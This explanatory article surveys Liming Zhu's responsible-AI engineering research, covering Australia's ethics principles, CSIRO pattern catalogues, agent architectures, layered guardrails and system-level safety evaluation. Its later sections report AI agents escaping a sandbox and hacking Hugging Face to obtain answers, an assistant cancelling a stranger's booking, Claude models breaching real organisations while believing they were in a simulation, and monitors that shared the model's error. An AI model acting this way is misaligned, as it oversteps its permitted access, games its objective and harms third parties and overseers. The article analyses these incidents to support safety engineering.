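# Liming Zhu on responsible AI engineering, system-level safety and Australian AI standards

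## Who Liming Zhu is and the problem he set out to solve

Liming Zhu is a software architecture researcher in Australia who works on responsible AI, which means developing and using AI so that it benefits people, society and the environment and meets stated ethical principles. He is a research director at CSIRO, the country's national science agency, and a conjoint professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). He and several colleagues have argued that responsible AI is largely an engineering problem, and that engineers have to work on the whole system around an AI model as well as on the model.

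Software architecture is the study of what each component of a large program does and how it passes data to the others. Zhu received his doctorate from UNSW in 2007 and worked from 2006 to 2015 at NICTA, a national information technology research centre, where he led a research group, according to CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu*. His earlier work included a reference architecture (a template of components and connections) for exchanging data among Australian lenders. In 2015 he became a research director at Data61, CSIRO's digital research unit. He headed the unit in 2025 and 2026 before taking his present post.

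Most of his research on responsible AI is joint work. Qinghua Lu, who is first author on many of the papers, led CSIRO's team on software engineering for AI in 2022 (Donnellan, 2022). Lu is now also a CSIRO research director and sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI (UN, *Panel Members*). Other regular co-authors are Xiwei Xu, Zhenchang Xing and Jon Whittle, who directed Data61 in 2022.

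Zhu also represents Australia on the expert advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews the scientific evidence and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy. Bronwyn Fox held the Australian seat for the previous edition, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025).

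### The eight AI Ethics Principles

Much of Zhu's work starts from a short list that the government published in November 2019, the Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019). The principles are voluntary. In brief, they ask for:

- **Human, societal and environmental wellbeing:** the system benefits people, society and the environment.
- **Human-centred values:** it respects human rights, diversity and personal autonomy.
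- **Fairness:** it is accessible and does not discriminate unfairly against people or groups.
- **Privacy protection and security:** it respects privacy rights and keeps data secure.
- **Reliability and safety:** it works as intended throughout its life.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people can find out when AI is significantly affecting them or dealing with them.
- **Contestability:** people whom it significantly affects can challenge its use or results in good time.
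- **Accountability:** identifiable people answer for each phase of its life, and humans can oversee it.

Data61 wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), the discussion paper that preceded this list of principles, and CSIRO (2019) announced the public consultation on it in April 2019. Zhu was a research director at Data61 at the time, but he is not among the paper's eight authors or the four reviewers named in its acknowledgements. The acknowledgements also include unnamed Data61 researchers who contributed expertise, so he may have helped informally.

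The draft opened with net benefits, "do no harm" and compliance with the law. The government's final version dropped those three headings and added wellbeing, human-centred values, and reliability and safety. Zhu's documented contribution is to the later question of whether an organisation could implement such principles, which had already been put to the public in the 2019 consultation.

### Why a principle does not tell a developer what to build

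A bank that wants its loan-approval software to be fair can measure fairness in different ways. One common measure, demographic parity, requires the software to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Another, equalised odds, requires it to approve the same share of those who would repay, and the same share of those who would not, in each group. If 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay and 50 of 100 in group B, software that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equalised odds but fail demographic parity by 30 percentage points. The fairness principle doesn't specify which measure to use, so somebody has to decide that, along with which groups to compare, how large a gap is tolerable, what happens when an applicant complains and who checks the figures next year, which the principle also leaves open.

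Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, described a field with plenty of work at two extremes, high-level principles and algorithms. Companies, governments and research bodies had issued nearly a hundred sets of principles, which broadly agreed with one another. Computer scientists had developed "ethical algorithms", which remove bias from training data, constrain the learning process, or correct a trained model or its predictions. Some come with mathematical guarantees. But these algorithms work only for properties that can be expressed mathematically, chiefly privacy and fairness, and they have little connection with the rest of software development. Contestability, for example, can't be reduced to a formula, because it requires a way to lodge a complaint, a person to read it and the power to reverse a decision.

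An AI model is the trained component, while an AI system is that model together with its software, data, tools, users and operators. Zhu and colleagues illustrated the difference with a project that predicted crop yields from satellite images and farm data. The farmers owned the data and did not want to hand it over, so the team used federated learning. They trained a copy of the model on a local server beside each farmer's data and sent only the model updates to a central server, which combined them.

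That arrangement dealt with much of the privacy problem, but the project met other principles less fully. A farmer could withdraw and have the data deleted, but the team would not immediately update the model to remove what it had learned from that data. The project had wellbeing as a general goal but no measure of it. A legal agreement covered accountability, but nobody had assigned it to particular roles. A test of the model's accuracy would have revealed none of these gaps. However, the authors applied their framework after the fact, so the project illustrates their approach without testing it.

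The chapter also distinguishes trustworthiness, which is how well a system actually behaves, from trust, which is a person's estimate of how it will behave. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. The farmers found federated learning hard to follow, and a mathematical proof of privacy would have done little to reassure them. They accepted it largely because they trusted the project team and knew that their data stayed on the local server.

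Drawing on earlier critics, the chapter argues that the gap lasted partly because AI is a young field. It has few equivalents of medicine's professional norms, legal duties to patients and tested ways of turning principles into practice. Zhu and colleagues add an engineering reason. An AI system receives a goal and works out how to reach it, so they consider it "impossible (not simply hard)" to specify every unwanted side effect in advance. They conclude that no single safeguard can guarantee a good result, and that developers need several, along with monitoring after release.

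The two explanations imply somewhat different remedies. If AI lacks professional duty and legal accountability, better software design cannot supply them. The chapter's remedies partly reflect this, since they include regulators, ethics boards and training as well as technical mechanisms.

### The 2021 interviews

CSIRO researchers interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at their own agency between February and April 2021 to learn what developers were doing about the principles. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reported the results from the standpoint of software development. Ten interviewees worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. Twelve led teams or groups. They had answered a call for participants or been recommended by another interviewee, and the researchers stopped recruiting when they judged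 that more interviews would add no new perspectives.

Each interviewee received a summary of the eight principles beforehand. Three interviewers, with backgrounds in machine learning, software engineering and AI ethics, spoke with each of them for between 22 and 59 minutes, with a median of about 37. The researchers marked each relevant passage in the transcripts with the principle it concerned. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, privacy and security in 17, accountability in 13, wellbeing in 11, fairness in 10, contestability in 8 and human-centred values in 3.

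*Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on the same interviews, explains that each person picked the three or four principles most relevant to their own work, and the conversation started from those. The counts are therefore not quite a ranking of what developers care about. Someone who models crops or genomes may well find reliability pressing and human rights remote, so the count of 3 for human-centred values is weak evidence that the other 18 people neglected them.

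The interviewees' accounts of their working methods are more useful. Teams tended to assess ethical risk only once, at a single step of a project. One interviewee recalled a lengthy privacy impact assessment that did lead the team to build in privacy controls. But Lu and colleagues call the general habit "done-once-and-forget" and judge it insufficient for systems that keep learning. Another interviewee gave the example of a medical model that no longer represents the current risks of a disease because it was built on ten-year-old data. Such a model could pass its assessment at launch and later mislead doctors, even if nobody had changed its code.

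The projects also often lacked verifiable requirements for ethical matters, such as a maximum difference in error rates between two regions, which a test could show had not been met. They had only a broad objective, or nothing. One interviewee, discussing work on forecasting grass yields, described the environmental benefit in terms that no tester could check. It was part of how a leader might present the project, and the interviewee said, "You do feel good about working on projects that provide environmental benefit."

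The study also found that teams had paid little attention to the design of the whole system. One interviewee, who worked on drones, asked what happens if a remote pilot tries to switch off the autonomous system but the radio link has failed. The drone needs a safe behaviour designed for when it loses contact, which improving the model would not provide. Principles could also conflict. Aggregating data, for instance, protects privacy but can leave a model with worse data to learn from. Developers usually followed one principle and overrode the other, but Lu and colleagues think the people with a stake in the system should decide.

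Not every interviewee accepted the principles as they stood. One thought explainability was needed only until people knew that a system worked most of the time.

Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, the fullest account of the interviews and one on which Zhu is not an author, that the opinions may not represent the wider community of AI developers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this too, but believe their study is "generalisable to most AI system development teams", which is too strong a claim. A bank or a social media company has commercial deadlines that a public science agency does not, and may also have a compliance department. Interviews with 21 self-selected researchers cannot show how common one-off risk assessment is elsewhere, or how often it leads to harm. According to the paper, most of them mainly built models for research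 projects, so the neglect of system design may partly reflect their jobs. All three papers draw on the same 21 interviews, so their agreement is not additional evidence.

Later research from outside CSIRO also found that developers lacked operational frameworks for applying ethical guidelines. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, who work at two Swedish universities, interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked the results with four industry experts. The interviewees worked at companies of ten to about ten thousand people. Most survey respondents rated the effectiveness of their organisation's responsible AI methods at the middle of a five-point scale. About two thirds rated collaboration across disciplines as important or extremely critical, but around 30 per cent never worked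 with experts from fields such as ethics or law.

This makes it more likely that the gap exists beyond one Australian institute, but it doesn't show how wide the gap is. The samples are small and drawn from the researchers' contacts and online forums, and only a minority of the survey respondents worked on AI. The Swedish team had also read Zhu's papers and set out to study the same gap, so its framing is less independent than its data. Most of its respondents, however, rated their organisation's decision-making on responsible AI favourably, and the ethical problems largely mirrored those of ordinary software. Part of what looks like a failing of AI development may therefore be an older failing of software engineering, which would still be consistent with Zhu's proposal to fix it with software engineering.

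### The 2022 roadmap

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) turned these complaints into a research programme in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*. They searched the literature for concrete solutions and excluded papers that discussed only high-level frameworks, which left 159 studies. They grouped their findings under governance, process and system. Governance ranges from regulation and outside audits, through an organisation's ethics committee and training, to the make-up of a single team. Process covers a project from requirements to operation, and system covers the design of the product itself.

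The roadmap proposes work to address the weaknesses that the interviews exposed. It recommends replacing one-off assessment with continuous checks on both outputs, such as accuracy scores, and outcomes, meaning whether the system brought the intended benefit and behaved appropriately. It also recommends that developers make ethical requirements measurable where sensible, and be able to trace each one back to the people who asked for it and forward to the code and test that address it.

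The roadmap treats the choice to use AI at all as an architectural decision. A team that does use it can lower the risk by having the system suggest decisions instead of making them, by releasing a new version to a few users first, or by making the system's actions reversible. Some of the components the roadmap describes lower risk directly, such as a switch that turns the AI off and a guard that lets it run only under set conditions.

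The review collected proposals and did not test whether they work. It also restates the interview finding about conflicting principles, which came from one institute, as "current practice" in general, with no new evidence. Its most contestable claim is that software engineers are "the key force" in the research because what finally reaches society is a system, though Lu and colleagues also want social scientists and others on the team. By contrast, Cathy Robinson, a CSIRO colleague who works with Indigenous communities, emphasised when Donnellan interviewed the group that year that technology alone cannot achieve responsible AI and that the cultural setting in which people adopt it is critical.

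The roadmap proposed that reusable design patterns could help a team trade one principle against another, and called for a catalogue of them. It did not claim to have settled how to make those trade-offs.

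## Design patterns for responsible AI systems

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides the collection of patterns that the roadmap called for. In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a problem that recurs in a given context. A familiar example from outside software is the flight recorder, which continuously records critical flight data so that investigators can learn what an aircraft was doing before it crashed. Lu and colleagues adapt this idea to AI as the "ethical black box", a component that logs a system's sensor data, decisions and their effects.

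Every pattern follows the same template, which covers the context in which the problem arises, the problem, the solution, its benefits and drawbacks, related patterns, and known uses (products or organisations that already apply the pattern).

A pattern gives a developer different help from a principle, an algorithm or a checklist. For the bank's loan software, the fairness principle sets an aim. An algorithm can adjust the model until its approvals satisfy one chosen measure of fairness. The team can use a checklist to confirm that it tested for bias. A pattern such as the "continuous ethical validator" describes a component that keeps comparing the software's decisions with the bank's requirements after release and alerts the team when they diverge. The developer also learns the pattern's main drawback, that it does not suit every ethical risk.

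In the 2023 opinion article *Connecting principles and practice*, Zhu argues that checklists can mislead unless rigorous, standardised practices support them. His examples are model cards and data sheets, standard forms that describe a model or a dataset. He prefers patterns because they record a solution's drawbacks and where it applies. But the catalogue has a pattern called "continuous documentation using templates", and its known uses include Google's model cards and Microsoft's datasheets. Whether such a form serves as a pattern or a checklist therefore depends partly on how a team uses it.

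### How Lu and colleagues compiled the catalogue

They reviewed academic papers and "grey" literature, which companies, governments and other organisations publish themselves. They searched five academic search engines and Google for material up to 31 July 2022, combining words for AI and solutions with words from Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles. After leaving out anything that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms, they had 205 academic items and 69 grey ones. They counted each company once, so Microsoft's 13 tools count as one item.

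The researchers then generalised their findings into patterns. For example, a few papers used federated learning to protect private data, so "federated learner" became a pattern. They looked for further known uses by hand. One researcher screened the literature and another checked a random sample of the decisions.

The method is good at finding proposed or announced safeguards but probably worse at finding failures, because a company has more reason to publicise a safeguard than to report that it failed.

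The patterns fall into three groups:

- Governance patterns concern rules and responsibilities. They range from certification schemes for a whole industry, through an organisation's ethics committee, to the make-up of a single team.
- Process patterns concern how a team works, from requirements and design to testing and operation. One is the "verifiable ethical requirement", which a person or machine can later check.
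- Product patterns are parts of the finished system or its supporting infrastructure, such as the ethical black box.

*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, February 2023) counted 63 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for process and 22 for products. The number depends on the edition. The catalogue paper describes only 14 product patterns, while the chatbot paper also lists components for particular principles, such as a "fairness assessor".

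The catalogue also forms Part II of *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*, a 2023 book by Lu, Zhu, Whittle and Xu. Before the patterns, the book adds an introduction for newcomers about who is responsible for making AI responsible, and a chapter that works through a thought experiment about a robot called Robbie.

### The AI mode switcher, field by field

The table below summarises CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, one of the product patterns in the online catalogue.

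| Field | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Context | AI systems should support people's capacity to govern themselves. |
| Problem | How can users turn the AI component on and off efficiently when they need to? |
| Solution | A switch starts or stops the AI component. In critical situations an expert can approve or override a decision before it takes effect, or a fallback can restore the earlier state afterwards. A built-in guard lets the AI run only under set conditions, and a recourse channel takes questions and complaints. |
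| Benefits | Users trust the system more because they can switch the AI off. They can also override its decisions. |
| Drawbacks | Performance depends heavily on the quality of the non-AI components. Repeated switching can cause trouble in a system that has to respond almost instantly. |
| Related patterns | These include the "digital twin", a simulation that can warn the user of a predicted risk, and the "AI suitability assessment", which asks whether a system needs AI at all. |
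| Known uses | Tesla drivers can disable or override Autopilot features. Human safety drivers can override Waymo's system. A staff member supervises Baidu's self-driving minibus and can switch to manual driving by braking. |

The entry would save a designer some work because it combines several safeguards that the roadmap listed separately. It helps less with the problem that worried the drone specialist in the 2021 interviews, which is that the pilot cannot use the switch if the radio link fails. CSIRO does not list this among the drawbacks. The built-in guard comes closest to solving it, since a designer could make it land the drone whenever contact fails.

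The known uses show that three companies let people take over from the AI. CSIRO gives no figures on how often drivers took over in time, or whether being able to take over prevented accidents.

### Combining patterns in one system

Federated learning, which kept each farmer's data on a local server in the crop-yield project, was an early case of the group combining several patterns. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible-AI-by-Design*, mark the federated learner as relevant to privacy and safety, but not to accountability or fairness. Accountability comes from a second component, the "co-versioning registry", which can record which local models and data went into each version of the shared model, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source. An "incentive registry" can record rewards for useful contributions, and a blockchain, a shared log that is hard to alter unnoticed,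 can hold both sets of records. The design is weaker on fairness. Lu and colleagues list sampling bias as a drawback of federated learning, and a record of contributions could help people notice an imbalance but would not correct it.

The chatbot paper combines patterns from all three groups. Its authors include employees of the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian, and its example is a financial services chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant platform. This chatbot is of an older kind than ChatGPT, which the paper opens with. It matches each customer's question to an answer that staff wrote in advance.

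The project starts with a governance pattern, a committee that assesses risks throughout the project. During planning, the team uses a process pattern, collecting "ethical user stories" from the people affected. In one example, an Indigenous customer wants answers in both English and an Indigenous language. The team turns this into a requirement that every response come with a choice of languages. At the design stage, staff write sample questions to train the chatbot, because records of real calls are hard to obtain. The paper recommends a diverse team for this work.

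The AI mode switcher is also used during implementation, but here developers approve any settings that machine learning suggests before customers see them. Testers then check the ethical requirements. The operator releases the chatbot to a small group first and reports the release to regulators and customers. After that, an ethical black box stores the conversations so that experts or outside auditors can review them.

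The language example also shows how hard it is to write a verifiable requirement. A tester could confirm that the chatbot offers a second language. But the requirement does not specify which Indigenous language or how accurate the translation must be, so a chatbot could pass the test and still be useless to the customer who asked for the second language.

Lu and colleagues identified risks at each stage and recommended patterns for them, but they reported no measured outcomes, such as whether the chatbot gave fewer harmful answers or attracted fewer complaints. They also had no comparison project that did without the catalogue. They based their claim that the catalogue is useful on having found a relevant pattern for each risk. However, they also found that the catalogue lacked two patterns they needed even for a conventional chatbot. These were blind testing and k-fold cross-validation,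 in which testers repeatedly hold back a different part of the data to check the model.

### Foundation models and agents

The searches for the catalogue ended four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT and similar systems rely on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The group drafted a reference architecture for such systems in 2023. The July 2024 revision, *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), divides them into three layers.

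The system layer contains the foundation model, components that gather context and improve the user's prompt, a database of documents for the model to draw on, and a filter that blocks harmful requests. The operation layer monitors the system with guardrails, which check or limit its inputs, actions or outputs while it runs. It also has a verifier, a continuous risk assessor and a log of what each component received and produced. The supply chain layer tracks where the parts came from, using version records, a registry of tools and AI bills of materials.

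One of the architecture's seven design decisions is whether to send the model's answer straight to the user or pass it first to a verifier, which can be a person or another AI model. Sending it directly is cheaper and faster. Lu and colleagues recommend considering a verifier where accuracy and trustworthiness are critical, and periodic checks where cost matters more.

They also expect foundation models to act first as a connector between the other components, and later to absorb most of them. They list four functions for the connector, drawing on a separate taxonomy of such systems: passing data between components, coordinating their work, converting formats, and supporting tasks such as logging. Within ten years, they expect systems to consist of either a chain of foundation models or one very large model, with few other components. They suggest dividing the software into small units with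 adapters between them, so that developers can replace a unit once a model takes over its function.

That makes the system easier to maintain, but it could also make it less safe. A separate verifier is valuable partly because it can catch the model's mistakes. If the model takes over the verifier's job, the same flaw could affect both the answer and the check. An engineering team might therefore want to keep some components separate even when a model could replace them.

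The evaluation of this architecture is weak. Lu and colleagues compared it with a chatbot that CSIRO itself had built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to help scientists assess AI risks, and concluded that the architecture was "complete and usable" because they could match the chatbot's parts to it. But a group that designs both a template and a product can expect the two to match. The team was also still building the chatbot's registry of AI bills of materials.

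An agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it, often using software tools. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, including Zhu, 2024) describes 18 patterns for agents, based on a review of 57 studies and a further search for known uses. Some patterns concern how an agent makes and revises a plan. Others concern how several agents cooperate, for instance by voting or debating. The template has a new field, "forces", for the competing pressures that make a problem hard.

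One design choice is how often an agent queries its foundation model while planning. With "one-shot model querying", the agent gets the whole plan from a single query, which saves time and money but can oversimplify a complex task and leave little explanation of the reasoning. With "incremental model querying", it queries the model at every step, which costs more but lets the model check its reasoning and a person correct it along the way.

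The extra queries might be worthwhile when a plan has many steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the plan succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If checking each step raised its chance of being right to 99 per cent, the plan would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, but it would take roughly ten queries instead of one. These figures are invented, and a designer would need real ones to decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benefits and drawbacks in their catalogue still need quantifying.

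*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025) proposed a method for evaluating an agent's whole architecture. It extends the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, in which evaluators and stakeholders write scenarios and work out how the system's design would respond. After reviewing 119 earlier studies, the researchers concluded that existing methods needed adapting for agents. Conventional software has a fairly stable structure that evaluators can inspect in advance, but an agent breaks a broad goal into tasks while it runs and may use different steps and tools for each request. It can also trade cost against convenience on the user's behalf, and its behaviour can change as it learns from feedback.

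AgentArcEval therefore focuses on the limits within which an agent makes such choices, such as a cap on computing costs. Evaluators first clarify the agent's goals and the laws and policies that apply to it. They then define the quality and guardrail requirements and review the design against scenarios, using a catalogue of general scenarios to help them write specific ones. Finally, they analyse trade-offs and list risks and recommendations. They can repeat the evaluation after release using data from the running system.

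The researchers tried the method on Luna, an AI assistant for tax work. Two of them work at Empathetic AI, which develops Luna, so the trial was not independent. To find out whether the method identifies the right risks, somebody would have to compare its list with what later went wrong.

### Do the patterns reduce harm?

A known use shows that somebody has adopted a pattern, or something like it, but not that the pattern reduced harm. In the catalogue paper, Lu and colleagues write that a diverse team "can effectively eliminate bias". As known uses, they cite a Google diversity report and inclusion programmes at Microsoft and Meta, but they do not connect any of these to a measurement of bias in an AI product. Some other known uses do not involve AI. For independent oversight, they cite the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil aviation accidents. Aviation may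 well hold lessons for AI, but using it as a precedent requires an argument that the two cases are alike.

Lu and colleagues accept part of this objection. They ended the 2023 paper with a plan to validate the catalogue's "utility, usability and effectiveness" in industrial projects. They also warn that an ethics committee may lack the expertise for a particular case, that a code of ethics relies on individuals to do the right thing with little enforcement, and that people can forge certificates. These warnings are useful, but Lu and colleagues rarely indicate how common or serious the problems are. A stronger test would be to give the catalogue to some development teams and not to others, then have outsiders count the failures in what each group built.

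Pattern catalogues also go out of date. The 2023 paper illustrates restricted access with GPT-3, which OpenAI then offered only to approved users. The forecast in the reference architecture also dated quickly, because Lu and colleagues could already cite working examples of the designs they placed five and ten years away. CSIRO has made some effort to keep its online edition, the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, current. It has a group of patterns for interaction between people and AI, links to the agent catalogue, and maps its patterns to the European Union's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Lu and colleagues concede that AgentArcEval may also become outdated, and plan to publish it as a "living document" that others can contribute to. The general ideas should last longer than the examples, because engineers were keeping flight records and building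 in redundancy long before the current wave of AI.

The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. Zhu says that responsible AI is neither a box-ticking exercise nor a one-off task, and that adopting one pattern may reduce one risk but introduce another. The template supports him, since a team that reads the drawbacks has to think about whether a solution fits, but teams aren't obliged to read them. The chatbot paper recommends a risk assessment at all six stages of development, and the catalogue paper describes such assessments as often one-off and subjective. Repeating a poor assessment at every stage would add paperwork without making the chatbot much safer.

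Choosing among patterns is also difficult. A small company cannot adopt all 63 patterns in CSIRO's *RAI Pattern Catalogue*, which the agency promotes as having "something for everyone working in AI". Liu and colleagues give developers of agents a decision model that compares the strengths and drawbacks of alternative patterns. Without evidence of how much each pattern helps, though, a company under pressure could choose a code of ethics because it is cheap and visible, and leave out the monitoring that would show whether anyone follows it.

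## AI safety as a property of the whole system

The pattern catalogues don't explain why a developer needs so many safeguards when AI companies already try to make the models themselves safe. Zhu argues that safety is a property of the whole AI system in its setting, so a team has to design for it and assess it there. He made this case most plainly in an August 2026 article for The Conversation, which CSIRO republished as *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026). Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, which may differ from what they literally asked for.

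### Three incidents and an argument

In July 2026 OpenAI set AI agents hard cybersecurity problems inside an isolated test environment. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Zhu calls this an extreme case of "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves the measurable objective while defeating the purpose of the task. Figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) fit his description. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems before the incident, and 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

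Zhu also describes a more ordinary case, in which an Australian asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The gym's booking software displayed restrictions to human visitors but did not enforce them, so the assistant was able to book further ahead than it should have. When the user asked it to move them up a waitlist, it cancelled somebody else's reservation.

His third example comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic told its Claude models that they were working in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model noticed signs that it was on the open internet, reasoned that it was still in an exercise, and carried on.

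Zhu argues that more rules would help only to a limited extent, because nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. He discusses Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a supervisory AI that pursues no goals of its own and estimates the consequences of a proposed action. A plan that includes cancelling a stranger's booking is much easier to recognise as a problem than to foresee. But the supervisor can be wrong, so Zhu would combine AI supervisors with software rules, security controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps.

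The article is a short piece for general readers and does not list premises. The following is a reconstruction of its argument:

1. Harm arises when a model is joined to tools, data and people.
2. Nobody can make a single AI perfectly trustworthy, including one that supervises others.
3. Safeguards of different kinds fail in different ways, so a combination can catch what each would miss.
4. Developers therefore have to engineer and assess safety for the whole system.

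The gym case is the best evidence for the first premise. The request was innocent, and the unenforced restrictions probably mattered little while only people used the website. The harm required the request, the unenforced restrictions and an agent able to act on the site.

The Anthropic case supports Zhu's system-level view less well. Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but revised this view in a fuller assessment published after Zhu's article. Its researchers had replayed parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better context would not have been enough, although Zhu had treated the episode as a problem of missing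 context.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in critical computer systems, have reached a conclusion close to Zhu's. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they recommend placing as little trust as possible in AI components and guarding them with several lines of defence. They reason that testing alone cannot give very high confidence, so engineers also need to thoroughly understand how critical components work inside. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object that attention is moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should move the other way.

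Their reasoning is also an argument against part of Zhu's list. An AI supervisor is itself a critical component whose inner workings engineers understand poorly, so a simple conventional check would be better wherever it is sufficient.

### Guardrails in layers

*Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-authored, contains the group's most detailed design for combining safeguards. In the Swiss cheese model, each layer of protection is like a slice with holes, and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim edition of the report that Zhu now advises, suggested the same approach for general-purpose AI and specified that the layers should be independent as well as overlapping.

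Shamsujjoha and colleagues reviewed the literature on runtime guardrails and arranged what they found along three dimensions:

- **Quality attributes** are what the guardrail protects, such as privacy, security, fairness or accuracy.
- **Pipeline stages** are the points at which it acts: on the user's prompt, on intermediate results or on the final result.
- **Artefacts** are the parts of the agent's work that it checks, including goals, plans, reasoning, memory, tools and other agents.

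A designer might therefore choose a privacy guardrail for prompts and a security guardrail for tools. The paper also lists 13 actions a guardrail can take. It can block, filter, flag, modify or validate something; retry a step, defer it or ask a person to approve it; fall back to an earlier state; send parallel requests; isolate a component; keep a backup; or have another agent evaluate a result. Not every action suits every target. For example, a guardrail can filter personal details out of a prompt, but it can only flag, modify or validate an agent's reasoning, or bring in a person.

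The design predates the gym incident but is easy to apply to it. The checks in this table are illustrative and use actions that the paper pairs with each target.

| Target | Possible guardrail | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Flag that moving up a waitlist may depend on another person losing a place, and ask the user what is acceptable. | The request looks harmless. |
| Plan | Block any plan that includes cancelling another member's reservation. | The plan describes the step vaguely, as "free up a place". |
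| Tool | Block a cancellation unless the reservation belongs to the user. | The assistant cannot tell who owns the reservation, or reaches the website by another route. |
| Intermediate result | Flag a notice that somebody else's reservation has gone. | The other member has already lost the place. |
| Final result | Fall back by restoring the reservation. | The gym's software does not allow it. |

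The check on the tool is probably the strongest because it compares two account names without interpreting the assistant's wording. But the simplest remedy would have been for the gym to enforce its own restrictions. Neither the user nor the company behind the model controlled that part of the system.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues did not test the architecture in operation because they considered that outside the paper's scope. They also inferred some of the pairings of targets and actions. The paper therefore offers a way to look for missing safeguards but does not measure how much harm the full set would prevent.

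### When layers share a blind spot

The benefit of layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, only 1 in 1,000 harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three.

Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. Each layer still misses 10 per cent, so testing it separately would give the same result as before. But the shared blind spot lets through 5 per cent of harmful actions, or 500 out of 10,000, and the remaining misses add only one or two more. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would catch none of those 500, while one that missed an unrelated 10 per cent would cut them to about 50.

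*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) supports this view with a theorem about single decisions on whether to allow an action. The information available to a check limits how well it can avoid both missed violations and needless blocks, and no combination of checks using the same information can beat that limit. Three AI supervisors reading the same plan may therefore provide less protection than one supervisor and a database showing who owns each reservation.

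Anthropic found a real example of a shared error when it ran new monitors on the records of its incidents. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to the same false conclusion as the model, that the environment was a simulation. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

The calculation above also assumes that an agent tries each harmful action only once. If an agent can make 1,000 attempts against layers that together miss 0.1 per cent of them, it has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI's agents kept looking for weaknesses over several days and passed on what they found. A guardrail that blocks one action but lets the agent continue is therefore much weaker than one that also stops the agent. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects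 its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Evaluating the system as well as the model

If harm depends on how a model combines with the rest of the system, testing the model alone will miss some of it. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu, Zhu and Xing, 2024) separates model evaluation from system evaluation. In its example, a self-driving car's model may recognise objects well when parking, but the car also has to manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. For general-purpose AI, the paper proposes assessing capabilities at both levels, because tools, guardrails and users can change what the model can do.

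They also assign evaluations to organisations in the supply chain and to stages of development and use. The company that produces a model usually tests it internally, without involving the organisation that will deploy it and knows the setting. In the gym case, the model's producer could have tested whether the model would harm a third party to satisfy a user. The assistant's provider could have tested the assistant on a copy of a booking website that didn't enforce its restrictions. The framework also has a category for "affected entities", which would cover the member who lost a place.

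The paper defines terms and maps responsibilities but contains no trial evaluation. It also leaves out how AI and conventional components work together, which Xia and Zhu call critical but outside their scope. That is a serious omission in an argument for looking at whole systems, since the gym incident happened where the assistant interacted with ordinary booking software.

System evaluation also has far more situations to cover. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of behaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

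### How much still depends on the model

Critics of the system view can point out that a model keeps its dangerous capabilities wherever it is used. If a model can discover unknown security flaws, every product built on it can too, including products whose operators neglect the safeguards. OpenAI expects many other models, some of them open-source, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A person who runs such a model privately can leave out every guardrail around it.

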